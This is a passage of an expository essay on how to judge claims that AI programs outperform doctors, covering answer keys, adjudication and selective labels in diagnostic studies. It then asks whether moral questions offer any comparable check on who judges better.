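Even decades of follow-up might not reveal a modest effect on deaths. At 12 deaths per 1,000 screened women, each of MASAI's groups would eventually have about 630 deaths from breast cancer. If AI-supported reading prevented one in twenty of them, the groups would differ by about 32 deaths, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 35. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to run a much larger trial or combine the results of several trials.

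## When doctors write the answer key or outcomes are missing

Breast cancer researchers can wait to see who develops cancer, but researchers comparing machines with doctors often can't check the answers this way. In some studies, other doctors write the answer key or score the answers. In others, researchers know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. A program can then appear to beat doctors even though nobody has shown that it was right where they were wrong.

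### A language model's second opinions on emergency patients

In April 2026 the journal Science published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 series of models with physicians. The draft's title began with "Superhuman performance" instead of "Performance" (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI has since replaced these models with stronger ones, but the study's design matters more here than the scores.

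The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency room. The o1 model and two internal medicine specialists read the notes available at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

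| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues report significant differences only at the first two stages.

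According to the draft, two physicians who co-wrote the study read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis, which served as the correct answer. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. They gave a list the same score, from 0 to 5, only 54% of the time and settled their differences by discussion.

They also tried to guess whether a person or a machine had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But the first guessed correctly for 15.2%, apparently of all lists, which would mean that when that grader did guess, more than nine in ten guesses were right. Some lists were evidently recognizable, though this didn't necessarily bias the scores.

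The graders could see later scans, blood tests and the course of the illness, so the final diagnosis rested on more than the triage notes. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the model correctly suggested inflammation of the heart caused by lupus, an autoimmune disease.

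But as with the old mammograms, the outcomes depended on which tests doctors had ordered. If the model had correctly suggested a rare disease that nobody tested for, the graders would probably have marked it wrong.

The experiment also did not test whether the model's advice would have helped anyone. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to give second opinions, not to manage patients. Adam Rodman, one of the two graders, agrees that good diagnosis does not by itself improve care, in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*

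### Established diagnoses and physicians' rubrics

The study's other experiments differed in how much the right answer depended on physicians' opinions. The table omits an experiment on estimating probabilities, in which the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-4.

| Cases | What counted as correct | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published case conferences | The published diagnosis | 78.3% listed it | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
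| 76 emergency patients, at triage | The final diagnosis in the full record | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| 6 older diagnostic cases | A rubric for diagnosis, reasoning and next steps | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| 20 teaching cases, in four stages | A 10-point scale for written reasoning | 78 of 80 perfect | 28 of 80 perfect |
| 5 treatment cases | Rubrics developed with 25 physicians | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |

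The case conferences are difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes with their solutions, which usually rest on a laboratory test or a tissue sample. These solutions are the strongest answer key of the five, but "listed it" is a generous standard. In one case, the model received full marks for suggesting anthrax first and the correct diagnosis, infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, third. Its first suggestion was right in 52% of cases.

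The model may also have seen some of these cases in training. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones. The difference could be due to chance, so memorization probably does not explain most of the score.

For the same conferences, physicians graded the model's choice of the next test. They gave full marks only if its plan was nearly identical to what the patient's doctors had done. A different test that would also have led to the diagnosis got half marks, even if it was quicker or safer. The model got full marks in 87.5% of cases, so it usually chose what good doctors chose, but the scale could not show that it chose better.

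The model's largest leads came on the treatment and teaching cases, which were scored with physicians' rubrics. A rubric gives points for what someone writes down, which favors a model that writes long, complete answers over a doctor who leaves out the obvious. In the 20 teaching cases, the model almost always got a perfect score for its written reasoning, but it was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss. The rubric results may still reflect better judgment, but like the MYCIN panel's ratings, they measure what physicians approve of.

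### How discussion changed the scores for eye disease

An older study shows how much the scores can depend on how doctors produce the answer key. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, then discussed every image on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus, a form of adjudication.

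By the consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had recognized only 74% to 82% of these. Their majority vote had recognized 88% and missed 25 images, 22 of which it had graded as showing no disease. In a separate group of eye doctors, a common mistake was to overlook microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

The scores of Google's grading models changed too. The table gives the chance that each model rates a random image with moderate or worse disease above a random image without it:

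| Model | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two earlier models scored lower against the consensus than against the majority vote, while the final model kept its score. A microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less in the original model's images, so the model probably missed some of the same signs as the doctors, and the majority vote hid these errors. The majority vote also hid much of the improvement from sharper images. In detecting even mild disease, they raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 1% against the majority vote.

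The final model missed 6 of the 210 diseased images, while each specialist missed between 38 and 54. But it raised 123 false alarms among the other 1,603 images, compared with about 11 to 14 for each specialist. Krause and colleagues had set it to miss as few diseased images as possible, and concluded that it was about as good as the specialists overall, not better.

The consensus came from the specialists' own discussions, which gave them an advantage. But in those discussions they agreed on more precise definitions than doctors normally use, so some of the earlier "mistakes" counted against them were differences in definition. Everyone was also looking at the same photographs, so the consensus would still miss any sign of disease that all three specialists considered harmless.

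### Is a patient's report of pain a verdict?

In the knee X-ray study mentioned earlier, the patients supplied the labels. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the study, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients whom radiologists had given the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so most of it seemed to come from outside the knee, for example from stress.

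The researchers trained a program on 25,049 X-ray observations to predict the pain that patients reported, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Comparing patients with the same predicted pain reduced the gap to 6.1 points. The program's predictions thus accounted for 43% of the gap, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard scale leaves out.

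Whether patients' reports can serve as the standard depends on what is being judged. A patient knows better than any radiologist how much a knee hurts, so *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* treats the change of label as a correction that brought the measurement closer to what patients experience. But patients' reports are imperfect measures of pain. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* notes that patients with foot and ankle problems reported more pain to surgeons than to nurses, perhaps to get treatment sooner. People also find it hard to remember how intense their pain was, according to *Racialized disparities in pain and pain care among Belgian youth*.

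Patients cannot tell whether damage in the knee causes their pain. A program that predicts the pain cannot settle this either, because it may rely on something else in the image. Researchers at Dartmouth Health used X-rays from the same collection to train models that "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between clinical centers, so a program might predict an outcome by recognizing which center took the X-ray.

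The knee researchers checked for such shortcuts. Their program still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades among patients of the same race or income group, and they found no sign that it depended on one center. It also identified patients whose pain would be severe at later visits, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial pain. These checks make it more likely that the program found something real in the knee, but they can't rule out every shortcut.

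The radiologists were also grading visible damage, not predicting pain, so the study shows a weakness in their scale rather than in their ability to apply it. Even the program explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Using the program's score to decide who qualifies for surgery would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, but only the results of surgery could show whether those patients would benefit.

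### Patients whom nobody tested

Sometimes a reliable answer exists for only some of the patients. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that this problem, called selective labels, also arises in court. A judge decides which defendants to release before trial, and nobody can observe whether those who stayed in jail would have missed their court date if released.

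Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency room and a program rates 200 of them as being at high risk of a blocked heart artery. Doctors test 100 of these and 100 of the other 800. The last two columns give the number of blockages they might have missed:

| Program's rating | Tested | Blockages found | Untested | Missed, if doctors chose at random within each rating | Missed, if doctors had good reasons |
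|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Low risk | 100 | 5 | 700 | 35 | 7 |

If the doctors chose whom to test at random, 30 of the other 100 high-risk patients had a blockage, and the doctors should have followed the program and tested all 100. If they had good reasons for not testing those patients, such as a reassuring conversation or a normal heart tracing that the program never received, testing them would have found only two blockages. The hospital's test results are the same either way.

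The program rated 30 of the 35 tested patients with a blockage as high-risk, a sensitivity of 86%. That overstates its sensitivity among all patients, which would be 60% (60 of 100) if doctors chose at random whom to test and 73% (32 of 44) if they had good reasons for their choices.

Statisticians can estimate the missing results if the doctors' choices depended only on information the program also had and doctors tested at least some patients of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable to assume, because people whom experts can easily rule out never enter the labeled data.

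A program can learn a rule that is backward for untested patients. Suppose doctors test someone with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) only when a blood test is alarming. Among tested patients, a normal ECG may then go with a blockage, so a program given only ECGs learns to rate normal ones as dangerous. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, 2026) describes a mechanism of this kind and tests three ECG models. On the measure used for the eye models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, they scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting which tested patients would have a procedure to restore blood flow. They scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, at predicting serious cardiac events among untested patients. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable because they measure predictions of different outcomes.

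### Looking for the heart attacks that doctors missed

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used later events to get around some of this problem. They studied 246,265 emergency visits at a large American hospital and trained a program on tested patients to predict who had a blockage that doctors would go on to treat. The program used only information available when the patient arrived.

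The researchers could compare the program's predictions with the results for patients who were tested. Testing led to treatment for 55% of patients in the tenth the program rated riskiest, but only 1% in the tenth it rated safest. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. Doctors were therefore testing many patients the program could have identified as unlikely to benefit.

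The program also rated many untested patients as high-risk, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume it was right. Its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among these patients, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same sample. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the estimated risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had evidently used information the program lacked.

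So the researchers checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or blockages that doctors diagnosed late. In the small group the program rated riskiest, 15.6% had such an event, compared with 1.1% of all untested patients. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%.

The researchers had already excluded patients with signs of frailty, whose doctors might have recognized the danger but considered them too frail for treatment. They then left out everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% still had an event, although doctors apparently had not suspected a heart problem.

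The last piece of evidence came from comparing emergency room shifts. Doctors tested more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift treated a patient depended largely on when the patient arrived. In the highest-risk group, patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference. This is the strongest evidence that doctors had been wrong not to test some high-risk patients, provided the shifts did not differ in some other way that affected those patients' survival.

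Even so, nobody can say which untested patients had a blockage. A death within 30 days may have had another cause, and a patient with a blockage may have survived without any recorded event or gone to another hospital. Comparing shifts also provides no information about patients whom no shift would have tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer showed that doctors overlooked a group of patients in real danger, but not how large that group was. By their estimates, doctors should have done anywhere from 15.6% to 99.5% more tests than they did.

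### A checklist for "better than doctors"

Anyone who reads that a program outperformed doctors can ask:

1. What was the task? Listing possible diagnoses from written notes is only a small part of looking after a patient.
2. Would the answer key be right if every doctor shared the same misconception? A biopsy result could be, but a rubric or a panel's consensus would contain the misconception.
3. Who wrote the key, and who scored the answers? Look for people who did both, who also took part in the comparison, or who could tell which answers came from the machine.
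4. Whose outcomes are missing, and who decided that? If doctors chose whom to test, look for later events among the untested, or for differences in testing that had nothing to do with the patients.
5. Which doctors took part, and what could they see? Two internists who read notes are not the best available emergency doctors at the bedside, so beating them does not make a program superhuman.
6. Did the program make fewer mistakes of every kind, or did it find more disease at the price of more false alarms?
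7. How many patients account for the lead? Twelve percentage points sounds like a lot, but among 76 patients it is nine people.
8. Could the program have seen the cases in training, or used a shortcut such as the hospital where someone took the image?
9. Did anyone use the program to treat patients, and did they do better than similar patients treated without it? This takes a trial, like MASAI, in which the program affects people's care.

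## Looking for a moral equivalent of game results and patient outcomes

We can sometimes check doctors' answers against a biopsy or a later heart attack, but it is much less clear what we could check moral answers against. Suppose a language model and a panel of ethicists disagree about whether a hospital may take organs from dead people who never said whether they wanted to donate. If the panel's answer is the label, the model loses a point even if the panel is wrong. To find out who is right, we would need a moral equivalent of the game results and patient outcomes that can settle disagreements in games and medicine.

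### How laypeople can recognize an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, signs of bias, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these.

A layperson who can't answer the questions in an expert's field seems unable to tell how often the expert gets them right. Goldman's solution is that a question a layperson can't answer at one time can be easy at another. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Today only an astronomer could say whether that is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can infer that this person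 knows something they don't.

Trust can then spread, because experts with good records can train others and vouch for them. But it has to start with answers that laypeople could check for themselves, which games and medicine provide. People who can't play Go can still find out who won, and people who can't read a mammogram can learn that a woman later had cancer.

### McGrath's missing check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that morality has no comparable starting point. Interviewed by Pierson and Gibert, in *Sarah McGrath*, she contrasts weather forecasters with two well-known philosophers. Peter Singer is a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they reduce suffering or increase well-being. Christine Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, for whom an act is wrong if the principle behind it could not hold for everyone. They will sometimes give different answers, and nobody can look out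 of the window to see which of them is right. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To establish that someone judges better than we do, we need to know which of that person's past answers were right.
2. With weather forecasts, we can find this out without forecasting anything ourselves.
3. With moral answers, we can find it out only by using moral judgment, either our own or that of people whose reliability is just as uncertain.
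4. We therefore end up measuring how far the person agrees with us, and someone who is right where we are wrong appears to be mistaken.
5. So even if some people are much better moral judges than others, we are badly placed to tell who they are.

The fourth step raises the problem of the faulty answer key again. McGrath (2023) observes that the people we credit with an unusually accurate sense of right and wrong tend to be those who already agree with us on specific issues.

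In 2007 Michael Cholbi raised a related problem about the credentials of moral experts. The only people who can recognize good moral advice are those who don't need it. His *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. That makes the credentials harder to check, since Singer and Korsgaard disagree about which theory that is.

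McGrath leaves open the possibility that moral experts exist and that it is sometimes acceptable to defer to someone else's moral judgment. She also calls the contrast with other subjects a difference of degree, because we get some feedback on moral questions. The table shows how six possible sources of a verdict do on the five tests of a good one.

| Candidate | Independent of both parties | Accepted beforehand | Arrives in time | Covers the disputed cases | Unaffected by the judgment |
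|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on welfare | The effects are, the choice of standard is not | If both sides care only about welfare | Often | Disputes about consequences | Mostly |
| Success of societies | Partly | Rarely | After generations | Few | No |
| Later regret or endorsement | Partly | Sometimes | After months or decades | Not if those affected have died | No |
| Coherence after reflection | No | Often | Usually | Yes, but both sides can pass | No |
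| Convergence of traditions | If they developed separately | Rarely | Already available | Few | Partly |
| Agreement on clear cases | No, but almost everyone shares the opinion | Usually | At once | No | Mostly |

### Welfare and the success of societies

Welfare is a promising candidate because many moral disputes are about consequences. Two parents may agree that a punishment is acceptable only if it leaves the child better off, but disagree about whether smacking does. Researchers can find out by following children over time. Similarly, if people who take a neighbor's advice repeatedly see their quarrels end and their lives improve, even a bystander has some reason to think the advice is good.

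But doing the right thing can make a person's life worse, as when a witness testifies against a violent gang. We could count everyone's welfare instead. Suppose, though, that a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. By a simple count of lives, the surgeon should do it. Pierson doubts that any utilitarian would recommend this, but most people think it would be wrong even if the count favored it. They believe there are limits on how we may pursue good results.

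Using total welfare as the reference standard would settle the main dispute between Singer and Korsgaard in Singer's favor before anyone looked at a case. Riis similarly objected to grading chess champions with Crafty, because Crafty itself would come first by that method.

We could also look at how whole societies fare under different norms. McGrath suggests that unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust. A rule that keeps provoking revolt probably harms somebody, whatever its defenders believe. But a government can prevent unrest by terrifying people, and a reform can cause unrest by taking privileges away. Societies also differ in so many ways that researchers would struggle to trace their success to a single norm. They would have to decide whether success means wealth, stability or freedom. People who grow up with a norm may also learn to value whatever it produces.

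### Regret and reflection

The people affected by a decision often know best what it did to them, just as patients know how much a knee hurts. Later judgments can also be better informed. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, points out that before a difficult moral decision we gather information, look for biases and talk to others because we expect our future selves to judge better. Afterward, we can often say what was wrong with our first reaction, for example that it overlooked an important consideration.

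McGrath describes how this could produce a track record. If I have often disagreed with you and later come around to your view, I may reasonably expect you to be right about our current disagreements too. Developers could test a language model this way by recording its answers and a person's, then asking the person again after a year of reflection. They would have to hide the model's answers until then, because a persuasive model could otherwise raise its score by changing the person's mind.

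Even a careful version of this test would measure changes of mind, which are not always improvements. People often come to approve of a choice because they have had to live with it, and they regret reasonable choices that turned out badly by chance. Someone who spends the year among fanatics may endorse fanaticism by the end.

Another kind of reflection is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. This exposes contradictions, and both sides of a dispute can use it immediately. But the result depends on the beliefs people start with. Phillips (2020), in a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, repeats its example of someone who starts out convinced that morality requires us to kill at random now and then. Careful reasoning could make this person's beliefs consistent without removing that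 conviction.

Phillips replies that the method may still be the best a society can do. If people reason well from what they sincerely believe, a false starting point is bad luck and does not make them unreasonable. This is a fair defense of the people, but a verdict has to show whose belief is true. Reasonable people can be wrong, as chess players were when they trusted the old analysis of two bishops against a knight.

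Lohmar goes further and argues that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person because they have more time for reflection, more training and more criticism from colleagues. McGrath objects that philosophers with all these advantages still contradict one another. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong. Lohmar could be right about philosophers' average reliability across all moral questions, but that would not help settle the questions that divide them.

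### Traditions that agree

A moral conclusion is less likely to come from one tradition's prejudice if traditions with different religions and histories all reach it. Go programs that learned without human games gave many human openings the same kind of support by arriving at them too.

Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts shows how much such support is worth. Write *X* and *Y* for the facts that two traditions each accept a claim *H*. Learning of the first tradition's view multiplies the odds that *H* is true by

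P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)

and learning that the second agrees multiplies them again, by

P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)

Suppose each tradition has an 80% chance of accepting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the first tradition accepts the claim, the odds that it is true double, and they double again if the second accepts it independently. But if the second has a 90% chance of following the first, whether the claim is true or false, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and so adds no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

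Moral traditions have borrowed from one another through trade, conquest and migration. Even isolated traditions share a human psychology that may incline them all to favor relatives over strangers, whether or not that is right. We also can't measure the 80% and the 40%, because to find out how often a tradition accepts true moral claims, we would first have to know which moral claims are true.

### Testing judges on clear cases

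Almost everyone agrees about some moral questions. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020), a psychological study, gives stealing, lying and cheating as examples of things people probably agree are immoral. Clear cases like these could be used as a test. A judge who approved of cruelty for fun would fail, and hardly anyone would dispute the result. Such a test gives a machine a track record, which can show that it is a worse moral judge than most people.

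A test on clear cases can't so easily show that a machine is better than people, because people already get those cases right. Suppose Singer and Korsgaard both score 100 out of 100 on them, then disagree about 40 harder yes-or-no questions. At least one of them is wrong each time, and their perfect scores don't show which. Doing well on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones, just as the newer version of Transpara improved mainly on cancers that radiologists already found.

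Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, explains that theories can agree on easy cases and still disagree about much else. Everyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic agrees that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 7 is prime. The mathematician Edward Nelson can agree too, even though he rejected the principle that every natural number has a successor. Moral theories can likewise agree that burning babies for fun is wrong and disagree about almost everything controversial.

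Some questions fall between the clear and the controversial cases, and people get them wrong only because they overlooked something. A labeler might condemn a nurse for breaking a promise without noticing that keeping it would have endangered a patient. If a machine points out the danger and the labeler then agrees, this is some evidence that the machine read the case better. The case resembles the pyramid question, where the examiners accepted the correction once they saw the reason for it.

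We can also look for signs that a judge is unreliable, even when we don't know the right answer. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug company sponsors did. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) applies this to morality. McGrath had conceded that opponents of slavery had good reason to think money from the slave trade distorted the other side's judgment. Nobody has an independent check showing that money makes moral judgments less accurate, but it makes other judgments less accurate, so it probably affects moral ones the same way.

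Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, turns this into a general method. Researchers would measure how often each psychological process produces true beliefs, then use the result to estimate how likely the moral beliefs it produces are to be true. This could discredit beliefs that come from processes known to mislead people. But if researchers measure a process on nonmoral questions, they have to assume it is about as reliable on moral ones.

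In many current disputes, it isn't obvious that only one side is biased. McGrath asks whether one side in any present controversy clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or self-interest. Sherman thinks same-sex marriage and equality for women are examples. A language model has no money at stake, but the company that trains it does, and the model may have learned the biases of the people who wrote its training data.

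### Presumed consent for organ donation

Presumed consent means that hospitals may use a dead person's organs unless that person objected while alive. England adopted this rule for most adults in 2020, while people in the United States have to opt in. The dispute over which system is better is partly about facts and partly about values.

Imagine a country where 1,000 people a year die in circumstances that allow donation. Of these, 700 would have wanted to donate and 300 would not. The numbers below are invented:

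| | Opt-in | Presumed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who had registered their agreement | 400 | 400 |
| Donors who never registered but would have agreed | 0 | 180 |
| Donors who never registered and would have refused | 0 | 20 |
| Willing people who did not become donors | 300 | 120 |
| Unwilling people who did not become donors | 300 | 280 |

Presumed consent produces 200 more donors. If each provides three organs, 600 more patients a year can have a transplant.

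Data can settle much of this. Researchers can count donors and transplants, follow the recipients, and survey living people to estimate how many people who stated no choice would have refused. With data from enough regions and years, they may be able to separate the effect of the law from that of any publicity or extra transplant staff that came with it. If a machine predicted 600 donors and an ethicist predicted 450, the outcome could show that the machine was right.

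The same data cannot show how many people the new system wrongs, because people who accept every number in the table can still disagree about the answer. If only a person's actual wishes matter, the answer is 20. If silence never amounts to consent, it is 200, because another 180 people never agreed either. If the dead have no claim on their organs, it is zero.

Even people who agree on 20 still have to weigh those cases against the benefits. Let *w* be the number of unfulfilled wishes to donate that are as bad as one removal of organs against a person's wishes. Presumed consent leaves 180 fewer wishes to donate unfulfilled and adds 20 unwanted removals. If we consider only the wishes of the dead, it is better when

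20 × *w* < 180

or when *w* is less than 9. Including the patients who need transplants requires another weight. A survey could find the value of *w* that most people prefer, but that would be a consensus, which a better judge might reject.

The other candidates don't settle how much the wishes of the dead should count either. The 20 people whose wishes the hospital overrode cannot regret or endorse the result. Their families can, but their reactions would not resolve the dispute.

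McGrath distinguishes deferring to people because they know more facts from deferring to them because their moral judgment is better. She calls the second kind pure moral deference. A legislator could reasonably accept the machine's forecast of 600 donors if its earlier forecasts had been accurate, but their accuracy would be no reason to accept its value for *w*.

### Medicine also assumes that something matters

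One objection to this contrast is that medical verdicts also depend on values. A trial can show that a drug prevents deaths, but not that preventing deaths is good. If doctors may assume that it is, perhaps ethicists may assume that suffering is bad and use data to settle the remaining questions.

The objection is right when both sides share a goal. If two legislators want only to maximize the number of transplants, the donor figures can settle their dispute as well as a medical trial would. Medical evidence can't settle disagreements about goals either, such as how many false alarms or how much overdiagnosis people would accept to prevent one death from breast cancer.

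But many medical disputes don't depend on a goal. A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer even if the radiologist and the program differ on whether she should be treated. In the organ donation dispute, observation can likewise test the forecast of donor numbers, but not a claim about how much consent matters. Doctors can settle so many questions because they ask so many factual ones, and because patients mostly agree about the value of staying alive.

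### Does mathematics show that ethics could do without outcomes?

Mathematicians settle disputes by proof, without waiting for outcomes, so the lack of outcomes alone does not rule out verdicts in ethics. Clarke-Doane's *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics* describes one kind of proof as an argument that a computer could check without knowing what the symbols mean.

Clarke-Doane points out that a mathematical proof shows that a theorem is true if certain axioms (basic assumptions) are true. An ethicist could adopt moral axioms and derive conclusions from them just as strictly. For example, the axiom that a hospital may never use organs without explicit agreement implies that presumed consent is wrong. A machine could turn out to be better than people at finding such implications, and a proof checker could confirm this.

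Clarke-Doane argues that the apparent contrast between obviously true mathematical axioms and controversial ethical ones is mostly an illusion. The mathematician Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and George Boolos doubted several standard axioms about sets. Few mathematicians have a settled view about which axioms are true, but those who do often disagree. Clarke-Doane adds that these disputes are hard to blame on religion or self-interest, which can explain some moral disagreements. Mathematicians often support an axiom because it implies results they already find plausible, a method close to reflective equilibrium. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane accordingly argue that the intuitions behind mathematical axioms differ decisively from scientific observations.

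The comparison is weaker for the most obvious claims. McGrath notes that countless people in the past understood the claim that slavery is unjust and thought it false, whereas hardly anyone who understood 1 + 1 = 2 can have rejected it. Phillips suggests that a better moral equivalent is a modest claim, such as that if an action causes pain, that is a reason against it. Few people have ever denied this, but it does not settle what to do when there are also reasons for the action.

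A larger difference is that mathematicians can usually leave a disagreement about axioms unresolved. One can prove theorems with a disputed axiom and another without it, and both sets of results stand. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that this pluralism lets mathematicians disagree about fundamentals and still think that mathematics describes something real, and that moral disagreement differs in this respect. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, likewise holds that practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical ones don't. For example, two ethicists can agree on what follows from each view of consent to organ donation, but a hospital still has to decide whether to take the organs.

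Proof can therefore show that a machine reasons better from given moral premises, but people usually disagree about the premises in the disputes they most want settled.

### If there is a right answer, and if there isn't

Philosophers disagree about what the missing verdict means. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so for them the missing verdict limits what we can show, not what is true. Two bishops could already beat a knight in 1851, although nobody could prove it until 1983. A machine could likewise be right about presumed consent even if we couldn't tell. Realists can still hold that we have some moral knowledge. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them.

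McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) sets out a puzzle for realists. If there are moral facts, some people should know more of them than others, and taking their word should be as normal as asking a geographer where Tartu is. Yet it seems odd for a man to say that he gave up meat because his wife told him eating it was wrong, although it still seems fine to him. Realists can explain this by the lack of a check like game results or patient outcomes, which leaves him no good way to tell that her moral judgment is better than his. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a similar explanation, comparing his behavior to deferring to someone no better placed to judge. It also points out that the puzzle affects anyone who thinks moral questions have objective answers, including some philosophers who reject realism.

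Anti-realists can say that the verdict is missing because there is no independent moral fact to find. According to one form of relativism, the right answer for a person depends on that person's values. A machine could then be better than we are at working out what our values imply, and our later endorsement, after honest reflection, would be much closer to a real verdict. According to expressivists, a moral judgment is more like the expression of a plan than of a belief. If a machine's value for *w* differs from ours even though no facts are in dispute, its answer amounts to a different plan.

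The missing check can become a problem for anti-realists too. People argue about abortion or slavery as if one side were mistaken, and McGrath observes that anti-realists work hard to explain this and to recover a sense in which moral claims can be true or false. The better they succeed, the more they need to explain how anyone could tell which claims are true.

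## Later moral change as a delayed verdict

Kling and Horwitz published a defense that was supposed to let a knight hold out against two bishops, and it took 132 years for chess players to learn that the bishops generally win. Some moral verdicts might come late in the same way. In the 1780s a small group in Britain began to campaign against the slave trade, which most of their contemporaries accepted. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, as HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts, and today hardly anyone thinks the campaigners were wrong.

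According to the delayed-verdict proposal, later generations vindicate a contested moral judgment when they come to share it. If a machine disagreed with us about a moral question now, and people eventually accepted its answer, that would be evidence that it had judged better than we did.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote more than 60 manuscript pages arguing against the English law that punished sodomy with hanging. Louis Crompton, who edited the essay as *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), calls it the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham never published it, for fear of offending public morality. England and Wales decriminalized private sex between men aged 21 or over in 1967, about 180 years after Bentham wrote the essay.

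Bentham's conclusion is about as close as ethics comes to a move 37, a choice that nearly everyone would have rejected at the time and many people later accepted. He also reached it by applying a general principle, utilitarianism, while most people relied on learned disgust.

Evidence could have settled some of the essay's claims. Bentham denied that sex between men weakened them, reduced the population or threatened marriage, and pointed out how common it had been in ancient Greece and Rome. But someone could accept all these factual claims and still think the acts wrong, so Bentham also attacked the ascetic morality behind the law. Opinion later changed on that moral question, but there was no separate result to check it against, as there was when AlphaGo won its game.

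### Reformers whom later opinion condemned

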